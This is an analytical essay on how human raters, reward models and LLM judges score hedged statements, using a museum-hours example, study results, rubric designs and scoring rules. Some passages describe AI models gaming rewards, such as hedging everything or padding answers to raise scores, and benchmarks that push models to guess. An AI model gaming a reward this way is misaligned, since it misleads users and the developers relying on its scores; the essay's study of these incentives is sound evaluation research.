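Raters who reject hedged answers may be rejecting false content. When Zhou and colleagues tested models on exam questions, answers that expressed uncertainty were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If the answers in preference data are similar, raters who ignored hedges and picked the true answer would still reject hedged answers more often than confident ones.

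Raters may accept the possibility claim but find it useless. Few of Zhou and colleagues' participants would have relied on an answer with a weakener. Or raters may think the hedge is unwarranted because the model had the museum's hours in its search results. The preference data generally wouldn't show the raters' reasons.

Raters may also dislike the style of a hedged response. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), raters explained their choices in writing, and in one case they preferred the denser of two responses and found the other dull. Written reasons help, but they are often brief, and people aren't always good at explaining their choices. Movva and colleagues' most relevant category combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question, and a rater could easily object to only one of them.

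### Keeping the content the same

A better study would give raters pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge. For a museum that is open on Mondays, one pair would be "It's open on Mondays" and "It may be open on Mondays", and another would be "It's closed on Mondays" and "It may be closed on Mondays". Raters with different objections should then choose differently.

| What the rater judges | Preference when the content is true | Preference when the content is false |
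|---|---|---|
| Embedded content | None | None |
| Possibility claim, on the model's information | None | Hedged |
| Usefulness to the visitor | Plain | Hedged, because it misleads less |
| Style, if the rater finds hedges dull | Plain | Plain |
| Warrant | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence |

To identify raters who judge warrant, the experimenter would also have to show them the model's evidence and vary its strength. Even then, a relativist rater would look just like one who judges only the embedded content, because both would call "It's closed" and "It may be closed" false if they knew that the museum was open.

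Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *One Bias After Another*, using five reward models instead of people. They took true and false answers from four sets of test questions and worded each as either "The answer is …" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". In their view, a good reward model should rank plain true answers highest, followed by hedged true answers, hedged false answers and plain false answers.

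The table shows how often the plain version scored higher on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The figures for true answers cover questions where the reward model had ranked the answers correctly without hedges, and those for false answers assume no ties. The last column shows how much less often the reward model ranked the true answer above the false one when only the true one had a hedge, averaged across all four collections.

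| Reward model | Plain scored higher, true answers | Plain scored higher, false answers | Accuracy lost when the true answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 64.1% | 62.4% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% | 97.1% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% | 93.9% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8% | 71.7% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 97.6% | 27.1 points |

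On MMLU, all five reward models usually scored an answer lower when it was hedged, whether it was true or false, which matches the row for style. The penalty could be larger than the benefit of being correct. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged true answer above a plain false one only 46% of the time. The clearest exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on another dataset, PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version of a false answer above the plain version 63% of the time.

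The OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues tested, had the smallest penalty of the five. But it was also by far the worst at telling good answers from bad ones on a general benchmark, so the small penalty doesn't make it the best at judging hedges. The newer, more accurate reward models clearly haven't solved the problem either. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias towards answers with high confidence scores in every reward model it tested.

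Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, or a point in space. They found the direction that separates hedged answers from plain ones on average, then subtracted each answer's component along it. The accuracy lost to hedging fell to less than 2 points in every model. Average accuracy on the general benchmark stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty apparently did little to help the models recognise good answers.

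Human raters might have rejected hedged answers because those answers were more often false, rather than because of their style. A reward model trained on the raters' labels could then have learned the cruder rule that hedges are bad. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also expresses much more doubt than "may" alone. The earlier experiments with people, such as those about Fat Tony and Sally, don't show whether raters object to the style either, because participants judged each statement instead of choosing between two.

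Some developers penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, counts expressions such as "may be" and "possibly" and allows more of them in longer captions. Each one above the allowance multiplies the caption's reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges reduce it by 39%. This is meant to stop a model from raising its reward by hedging everything, which could work if judges evaluated only the claim that something is possible, since such claims are nearly always true. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead tells a language model that labels answers for honesty to check whether their confidence matches their correctness. A false answer with a well-placed hedge can therefore get some credit.

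### Two kinds of rater, one number

Even if every rater has a good reason for each choice, combining the choices can produce a preference that no rater has. Take the two earlier answers, "Entry is free on Sundays" and "Entry is free on Sundays, and it may be closed on Mondays", for a museum that is open on Mondays. Suppose 60% of raters judge the embedded content and prefer the shorter answer with probability 0.8, because the longer one includes something false. The other 40% judge the possibility claim by what the model knew and prefer the shorter answer with probability 0.3. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any pool of raters.

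| Group | Share of raters | Probability of preferring the shorter answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the embedded content | 60% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Judge the possibility claim | 40% | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| All raters | 100% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. A Bradley–Terry reward model sees only the labels, so it has to fit this figure. If d is the difference between the two scores and P(d) the probability that the formula gives for it, the average log-likelihood of a label is:

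0.6 × ln P(d) + 0.4 × ln(1 − P(d))

The likelihood of the labels is greatest when P(d) = 0.6, which makes the difference in reward d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The reward model therefore scores the shorter answer slightly higher, although one group of raters thinks it is much better and the other thinks it is worse.

If the developer then rewrites the instructions to ask whether the model's claims were reasonable given what it knew, and the first group shrinks to 20% of raters, the pooled probability becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 and the log-odds become −0.41. The longer answer now scores higher, although the answers are the same and neither group has changed how it judges. With these numbers, the preference reverses when fewer than 40% of raters judge the embedded content. Beddor and Egan's experiments suggest that changing the question can shift people's verdicts by that much, though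 their participants weren't rating models.

Training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. A language model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would never mention Mondays under the first instructions and would always mention them under the second.

Collecting more labels wouldn't reveal the split. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that put upper and lower bounds on each score to show how uncertain it is when training data are limited. With enough labels, those bounds should narrow around 0.41, which would make the score look more trustworthy even though it still wouldn't describe either group.

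### Is the disagreement noise?

One response is to treat disagreement as error. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite reports that more than 20% of labels in many preference datasets are noisy. They describe how developers filter out suspect labels or train reward models to rely less on any single label. The best argument for this is that some labels are careless guesses by raters who are tired or lack the expertise for a question, and a reward model shouldn't learn from them.

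In Liu and colleagues' model, a careful rater's label is a random draw from the population's preferences, while a careless rater chooses either answer with equal probability. If a share c of labels is careful and the population prefers the shorter answter with probability p, the observed rate of preference for the shorter answer is c × p + (1 − c) × 0.5. With p = 0.60 and 80% of labels careful, it is 0.58. This kind of carelessness moves the observed rate towards 0.5 but can't reverse the preference, so it can't explain the reversal in the museum example.

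Treating disagreement as error can also penalise careful raters. Suppose an expert judges the embedded content, while the rater being checked against that expert carefully judges the possibility claim. If they choose independently with the probabilities above, they will agree 38% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), whereas someone flipping a coin would agree with the expert 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues recognise that raters can legitimately differ, so they propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. The careful rater would pass that test 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-flipper.

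A second response is to keep the disagreement and model it as a distribution. Researchers who favour this want reward models to represent a range of preferences, or to adapt to individuals, instead of predicting the majority's choice. Their best argument is that a single number can hide a division among raters, as 0.41 does in the museum example. Recording both 1.39 and −0.85 would show the division. There is some evidence that modelling individual differences helps, since Movva and colleagues predicted new choices in the Community Alignment data better when they learned separate weights for each rater from a few examples. But a distribution doesn't show why raters' choices differ. In the museum example, it would record the change from 60% to 20% as a change in what raters want, when only the instructions had changed.

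Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many labels reflect preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or gave different answers to the same question months apart. They argue that some labels come from raters with no preference, and others from raters who formed one on the spot. Raters may also understand a criterion differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Their best argument is that developers can't sensibly decide how to combine labels until they know what the labels measure.

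In an analysis of two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of raters affects the results, but not that the remaining raters were right. Harm is also harder to judge than opening hours, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual assumptions can work well when one answer is clearly better.

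For hedged answers, the most useful part of Ghafouri and colleagues' argument is probably their point about criteria. A rater who always judges the embedded content and one who always judges the possibility claim could both pass every consistency check, because each has a stable preference about a different thing. In such cases, they recommend fixing the question and keeping personalisation for real differences in values. If a developer instead personalised a model to these two raters, one would get answers without "may" and the other would get answers that use it often, although both might want the same thing from a model when planning a museum trip.

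## How should a rubric ask about a hedged statement?

A developer who takes Ghafouri and colleagues' advice will try to fix the question before collecting labels. The obvious question, "Is the statement accurate?", is ambiguous when the statement is hedged. If the statement is "It may be closed on Mondays", a rater who answers "no" could be objecting to the opening hours, the model's evidence or the strength of "may", and the developer can't tell which from the label.

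Replacing the raters with a language model would only hide this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying an ambiguous criterion has to choose one interpretation. If it chose the same one every time, its labels would look consistent, but the developer still wouldn't have decided which question they answer.

### Four items instead of one

A better form separates the questions and gives raters what they need to answer each one.

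| Item | What the rater must see |
|---|---|
| 1. Is the museum closed on Mondays? | Opening hours from a source the organisers trust |
| 2. Did the evidence listed here leave Monday closure open? | The documents the model retrieved and the conversation so far |
| 3. Did "may" make closure sound about as likely as that evidence made it? | An estimate of how likely the evidence made it, and figures for how readers understand "may" |
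| 4. Did the hedge help this user choose a day? | The user's question and anything known about their plans |

Item 1 contains no hedge, so raters don't have to decide whether to ignore one. Item 2 specifies whose information counts by naming the evidence, so a contextualist and a relativist can agree on whether a particular guidebook rules out Monday closures. Items 2 and 3 together cover most of what raters mean by warrant, but a developer who also wants to know whether the model should have searched further needs to ask that separately.

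Raters should probably answer item 2 before they see the opening hours, because it is hard to judge what a guidebook left open once you know the answer. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell used this order when they asked participants whether Jed was justified and only then told them what Cindy knew.

The four answers below are about a museum that is open on Mondays, and each is graded both ways. For three of them, the model had only a city guide, which reports that a quarter of the city's museums close on Mondays but doesn't list this museum's hours. For the other, it had the museum's own page, which lists its Monday hours. For item 3, "may" counts as apt if the evidence supports a chance between 20% and 60%, the range of the middle 80% of answers for "may happen" in Kucharski's quiz.

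| Answer (evidence) | "Is it accurate?" | 1. Content true | 2. Left open | 3. Strength | 4. Helped the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's closed on Mondays" (guide) | No | No | Yes | Too strong | No hedge to judge |
| "It may be closed on Mondays" (guide) | Raters split | No | Yes | Apt | Yes, as a reason to check |
| "It may be closed on Mondays" (museum's page) | Raters split | No | No | Too strong | No, the model had the hours |
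| "It may be open on Mondays" (guide) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too weak | A little |

The verdicts in the second column are guesses based on the experiments with invented conversations. If they are right, the single item can't distinguish the careful second answer from the careless third. It also favours the fourth answer, although, given the guide, the museum was 75% likely to be open and "may" suggests closer to 40%. The separate items give each answer a different set of marks.

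Raters would still disagree about item 4, since some value a reminder to check and others think any sensible visitor would check anyway. The developer also has to decide how much weight to give each item. A test of knowledge depends mostly on item 1, while a test of honesty depends more on items 2 and 3. The developer can change those weights later without collecting new labels.

### Physicians and specific criteria

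The best evidence on how people grade hedges with specific criteria comes from medicine. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with models. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and one of its seven themes is responding under uncertainty. Physicians also graded some of the models' responses by marking individual criteria as met or not met, usually with two physicians per case.

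Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, covering 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. The rate was lowest for criteria about hedging (19.2%) and highest for criteria about seeking more context from the user (30.0%).

Hedges may be hard to grade even when the criterion is specific. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who did that at random would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so a disagreement rate of 22.5% is only moderately good. The rate for hedging may be low because more of those responses clearly passed or clearly failed.

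Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise agreement much. In their analysis, differences between criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and most of the variation came from the particular case. But HealthBench's criteria were already more specific than "Is the statement accurate?", so the result doesn't show how much a developer would gain by replacing that item.

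In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the message was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

This is some indirect support for showing raters the model's evidence. The information missing in HealthBench was about the patient or the request, and nobody varied what graders could see of the model's sources. The labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

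### Tests with no place for a hedge

Many tests give no credit for expressing doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and SWE-bench, a programming test. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. An answer of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up one.

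If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, a model does best by always guessing. The paper proposes including a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above 0 only when the probability p that the answer is correct is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that assigns a 25% probability to the museum being closed would lose 2 points on average by answering that it is closed, so it should output "I don't know" instead.

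In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA's questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a more cautious method, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. On accuracy alone, the cautious method lowered all four models' scores, and Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. But when the questions included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the cautious method raised all four scores, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55.

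These schemes still have only three outcomes: correct, incorrect and abstained. On SimpleQA, "It may be closed on Mondays" counts as incorrect if the museum is open, so any error penalty would be the same as for "It's closed on Mondays". The penalty encourages the model to say "I don't know" but not to say "may". Kalai and colleagues accept that scoring should be adapted to phrases such as "I would guess". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, recommends partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty but leaves open how much credit a given hedge deserves.

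Hedges can also get lost when a checker splits a long answer into separate claims and looks each one up. Suppose an answer about a museum says "Entry is free on Sundays, and it may be closed on Mondays." If the splitting step extracts "The museum is closed on Mondays", the checker will find it false from the opening hours. If it extracts "The museum may be closed on Mondays", the checker could find support in any page about museums that close on Mondays. The checker could also discard the claim as too vague to check.

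How the splitter treats hedged claims affects the score. Suppose an answer contains eight true plain claims and two hedged claims that would be false without the hedge. The answer scores 80% if the splitter removes the hedges but keeps the claims. It scores 100% if the splitter leaves out the hedged claims entirely, or if it keeps them with their hedges and the checker accepts both as possible. Anyone using such a checker can run a few hedged sentences through the splitter to see how it treats them, and should report this with the score.

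### Automated judges and hedged answers

Language models that act as judges have often marked hedged answers lower than unhedged answers with the same content. In an early study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o added common expressions of certainty or doubt to answers from two question-answering datasets, and people checked that the results read naturally. Five models then compared the answers with references. The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers originally written by GPT-4.

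| Judge | Plain answer | Same answer with doubt added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o also rejected 88.6% of incorrect answers when they expressed doubt, up from 82.1%. It seems to have been more likely to judge any answer incorrect if it expressed doubt. Adding doubt could reverse a comparison between models. When Llama-3-70B chose between answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, it preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added doubt to them.

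Nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, with three people assigned to each wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for doubtful ones, and Lee and colleagues conclude that hedges don't bias people as they do the models. However, the people agreed less about the doubtful answers (a kappa of 0.676) than about the plain ones (0.786). Perhaps some of them took the hedge into account, or perhaps the three who saw the doubtful answers would have agreed less whatever the wording.

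The study counts every verdict that changes with the hedge as a failure of the judge. That is right for item 1, but one of the doubtful answers begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge who marked it incorrect may have treated it as a refusal to commit, which would be reasonable under some tests' rules.

These judges are now old, but the problem persists. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve kinds of bias, including one related to assertiveness. Most of the judges tested had severe biases of many kinds, and even strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) introduces a harsher test, which pairs a false answer worded like "It is definitively established that…" with a true one worded like "It is possible that…". A judge could fail this test by penalizing hedged wording or by favoring confident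 wording. Finding out which would require changing the wording of one answer at a time.

A rubric could warn judges about hedges, but Lee and colleagues found that changes to the prompt helped without solving the problem. A simpler precaution is to ask about the hedge separately and remove it before asking a judge about the content, so that it can't lower the content score. Someone would have to check the edited sentences, because removing a hedge from a complicated sentence can change more than its strength.

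### Two hundred "mights"

Item 3 depends on knowing how likely the hedged claim was given the evidence, and often nobody knows this. A single outcome doesn't help much. If a model says that a museum might be closed, the museum would turn out to be open 70% of the time if the chance of closure was 30%, and still 20% of the time if the chance was 80%.

A large set of statements is more informative than a single one. Suppose graders check 200 claims that a model hedged with "might" and find that 60 of them, or 30%, are true. The median reading of "might happen" in Kucharski's quiz was a 40% chance, so a typical reader would have thought these claims more likely to be true than they were.

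The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 200 statements are independent, the standard error of the rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3 points, which gives a range of 24% to 36% for the underlying rate. With only 20 statements, 6 of them true, the range would be about 10% to 50%, too wide to be of much use to the developer.

The result also depends on which readers the developer has in mind. Using the 55% average from Karawani and Waldon's sliders would make the gap 25 points instead of 10. A reader who takes "might" to mean 20% would think the model had understated its case. Since readings vary with the topic, asking people how likely these 200 statements sound would be better than borrowing a figure from a quiz.

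Grading errors can also distort the rate. If graders were wrong about 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, they would mark 54 + 14 = 68 statements as true, a rate of 34% instead of 30%. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites studies in which such errors changed which measures of a model's uncertainty appeared to work best. It also notes that judges without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. If readers expect "might" statements to be true more often than they are, this leniency would make the model's "might" look more reliable than it is.

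Even a perfectly measured rate can hide bad hedging, as in this invented breakdown of the same 200 statements.

| What the model had to go on | "Might" statements | Proved true | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reason to expect it | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Hardly any reason to expect it | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All statements | 200 | 60 | 30% |

This model used one word for two very different situations. Its users would have learned more from "There's an even chance" in the first and "It's very unlikely" in the second. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more extreme example of how averages can mislead. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

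### Does a hedge reflect the model's confidence?

To break the statements down in this way, a developer needs an estimate of how confident the model was in each one. A common method is to ask the model the same question many times and see how consistent its answers are. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, collect K further answers and have a language model judge which of them contradict the original sentence s:

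confidence in s = 1 − (number of answers that contradict s) / K

Suppose the original sentence is "It's closed on Mondays", and of 20 further answers, 4 agree, 6 say the museum is open and 10 don't mention Mondays. The model's estimated confidence is 1 − 6/20 = 70%, although 6 of the 10 answers that took a position disagreed with the sentence. The estimate therefore works best when the question makes every answer address the same point. If the sentence is hedged, the judge also has to decide whether "It's open" contradicts "It may be closed". Human raters face the same problem, and removing the hedge first would avoid it.

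Repeated sampling also can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this limitation for agreement-based methods in general. If a model has learned the wrong opening hours, it may say "closed" in all 20 answers. An unhedged statement would then honestly express the model's high confidence but still be false.

Liu and Cohan used this method to calculate the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. Within a dataset, the averages for different hedges were close together, with a standard deviation typically between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. The confidence behind the same hedge also varied between tasks. Using a hedge's average on one task to predict the model's confidence on another gave a typical error of 12 to 29 points, compared with 8 to 16 points within the same task.

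Most models ranked their expressions fairly consistently across tasks, largely because Liu and Cohan included sentences with no hedge. When they left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether these models hedged at all was therefore more informative than which hedge they chose. An earlier study, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), also found that models' expressions of confidence were unreliable. Liu and Cohan tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not the strongest models available now, which may do better.

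Some hedging may be just a habit of style. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative texts by models with 150 by people. Phrases that sound uncertain without pointing to any particular evidence, which Bakhshi calls "performed hesitancy", were twice as dense in the models' texts. But the models were told to engage honestly with uncertainty and the people presumably weren't, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. It also can't show whether models use "may" out of habit, because Bakhshi counts modal auxiliaries as genuine expressions of uncertainty.

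### The incentive to hedge everything

Training a model on item 2 alone would be a mistake, because it would reward the model for putting "may" in front of everything. Possibility claims are nearly always true on the model's own information. A plain statement with a 90% chance of being right would score 0.9 on average, while the same statement with "may" would score 1. Present models seem to err in the other direction. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models tended to answer decisively and hedged little, but those models were trained under different incentives.

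Charging a fee for each hedge, as *ClaimDiff-RL* does, discourages this but also punishes hedges that the evidence supports. Another approach is to treat each wording as a forecast. Let q be the probability that readers typically hear in it, and let x be 1 if the embedded content is true and 0 if it is false. The score is 1 − (q − x)², a version of the Brier score that meteorologists use for weather forecasts. If the actual chance is p, the expected score is:

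1 − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the wording, so the model does best by choosing the words whose usual reading is closest to p. That term also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the model still does better if it finds out the answer. If we use the quiz medians of 40% for "may" and 75% for "likely", and treat plain statements as 100% or 0%, the best choices are as follows:

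| Chance that the museum is closed | Best wording |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | "It's open on Mondays" |
| 20% to 57.5% | "It may be closed on Mondays" |
| 57.5% to 87.5% | "It's likely to be closed on Mondays" |
| Above 87.5% | "It's closed on Mondays" |

Hedging everything is a poor strategy under this rule, because "may" earns at most 0.84 and a correct plain statement earns 1. But the rule rewards a plain "It's open" even when there is a 19% chance that it's closed, which a developer could fix by adding wordings for small chances. It also relies on a single reading of each word, although readers differ. And a model could raise its average score by filling its answers with common knowledge, so the developer would still need item 4 or something like it.

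### What the longer form costs

An answer with five hedged statements needs 20 judgements on the four-item form instead of 5. Raters don't have to make all 20, because the organisers can settle item 1 once for each question, and a program can work out item 3 from an estimated probability and a table of readings. That leaves two judgements per hedge. A developer who only wants to measure knowledge can stop after item 1.

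The work for item 2 is harder to reduce. A model may have retrieved 40 pages before writing one "may", and few raters will read them all. Showing only the relevant passages would save time, but whoever chose the passages would be deciding much of the answer. If raters can't see the evidence, the form should let them say so, because otherwise they will have to guess. When a model answers from its training alone, there are no retrieved documents to show, so it is probably better to drop item 2 and use repeated sampling to estimate the probability for item 3.

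### Which recommendations rest on tests?

The evidence for these recommendations is uneven.

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Tell the model how a test scores errors | Tested by Kalai and colleagues on four models |
| Remove hedges before an automated judge checks content | Lee and colleagues showed that hedges change judges' verdicts; using removal as the remedy is an argument |
| Show raters the model's evidence | Mostly argument, with indirect support from HealthBench |
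| Use separate items | Mostly argument, with support from experiments in which the question changed people's verdicts on invented conversations |
| Judge the strength of hedges over a set | Arithmetic, plus measurements of how people read the words |
| Score wordings as forecasts | Argument |

A developer could easily test the separate items on 200 hedged answers by randomly assigning raters to the single item or the four-item form, then comparing their agreement and the time they took. Only half of the raters using the four-item form should see the model's evidence, since the physicians' results suggest that information may matter more than wording. If raters agreed on items 1 and 2 but not on item 3, they would be disagreeing about how strong "may" sounds, and the developer could ask the model for a percentage instead.
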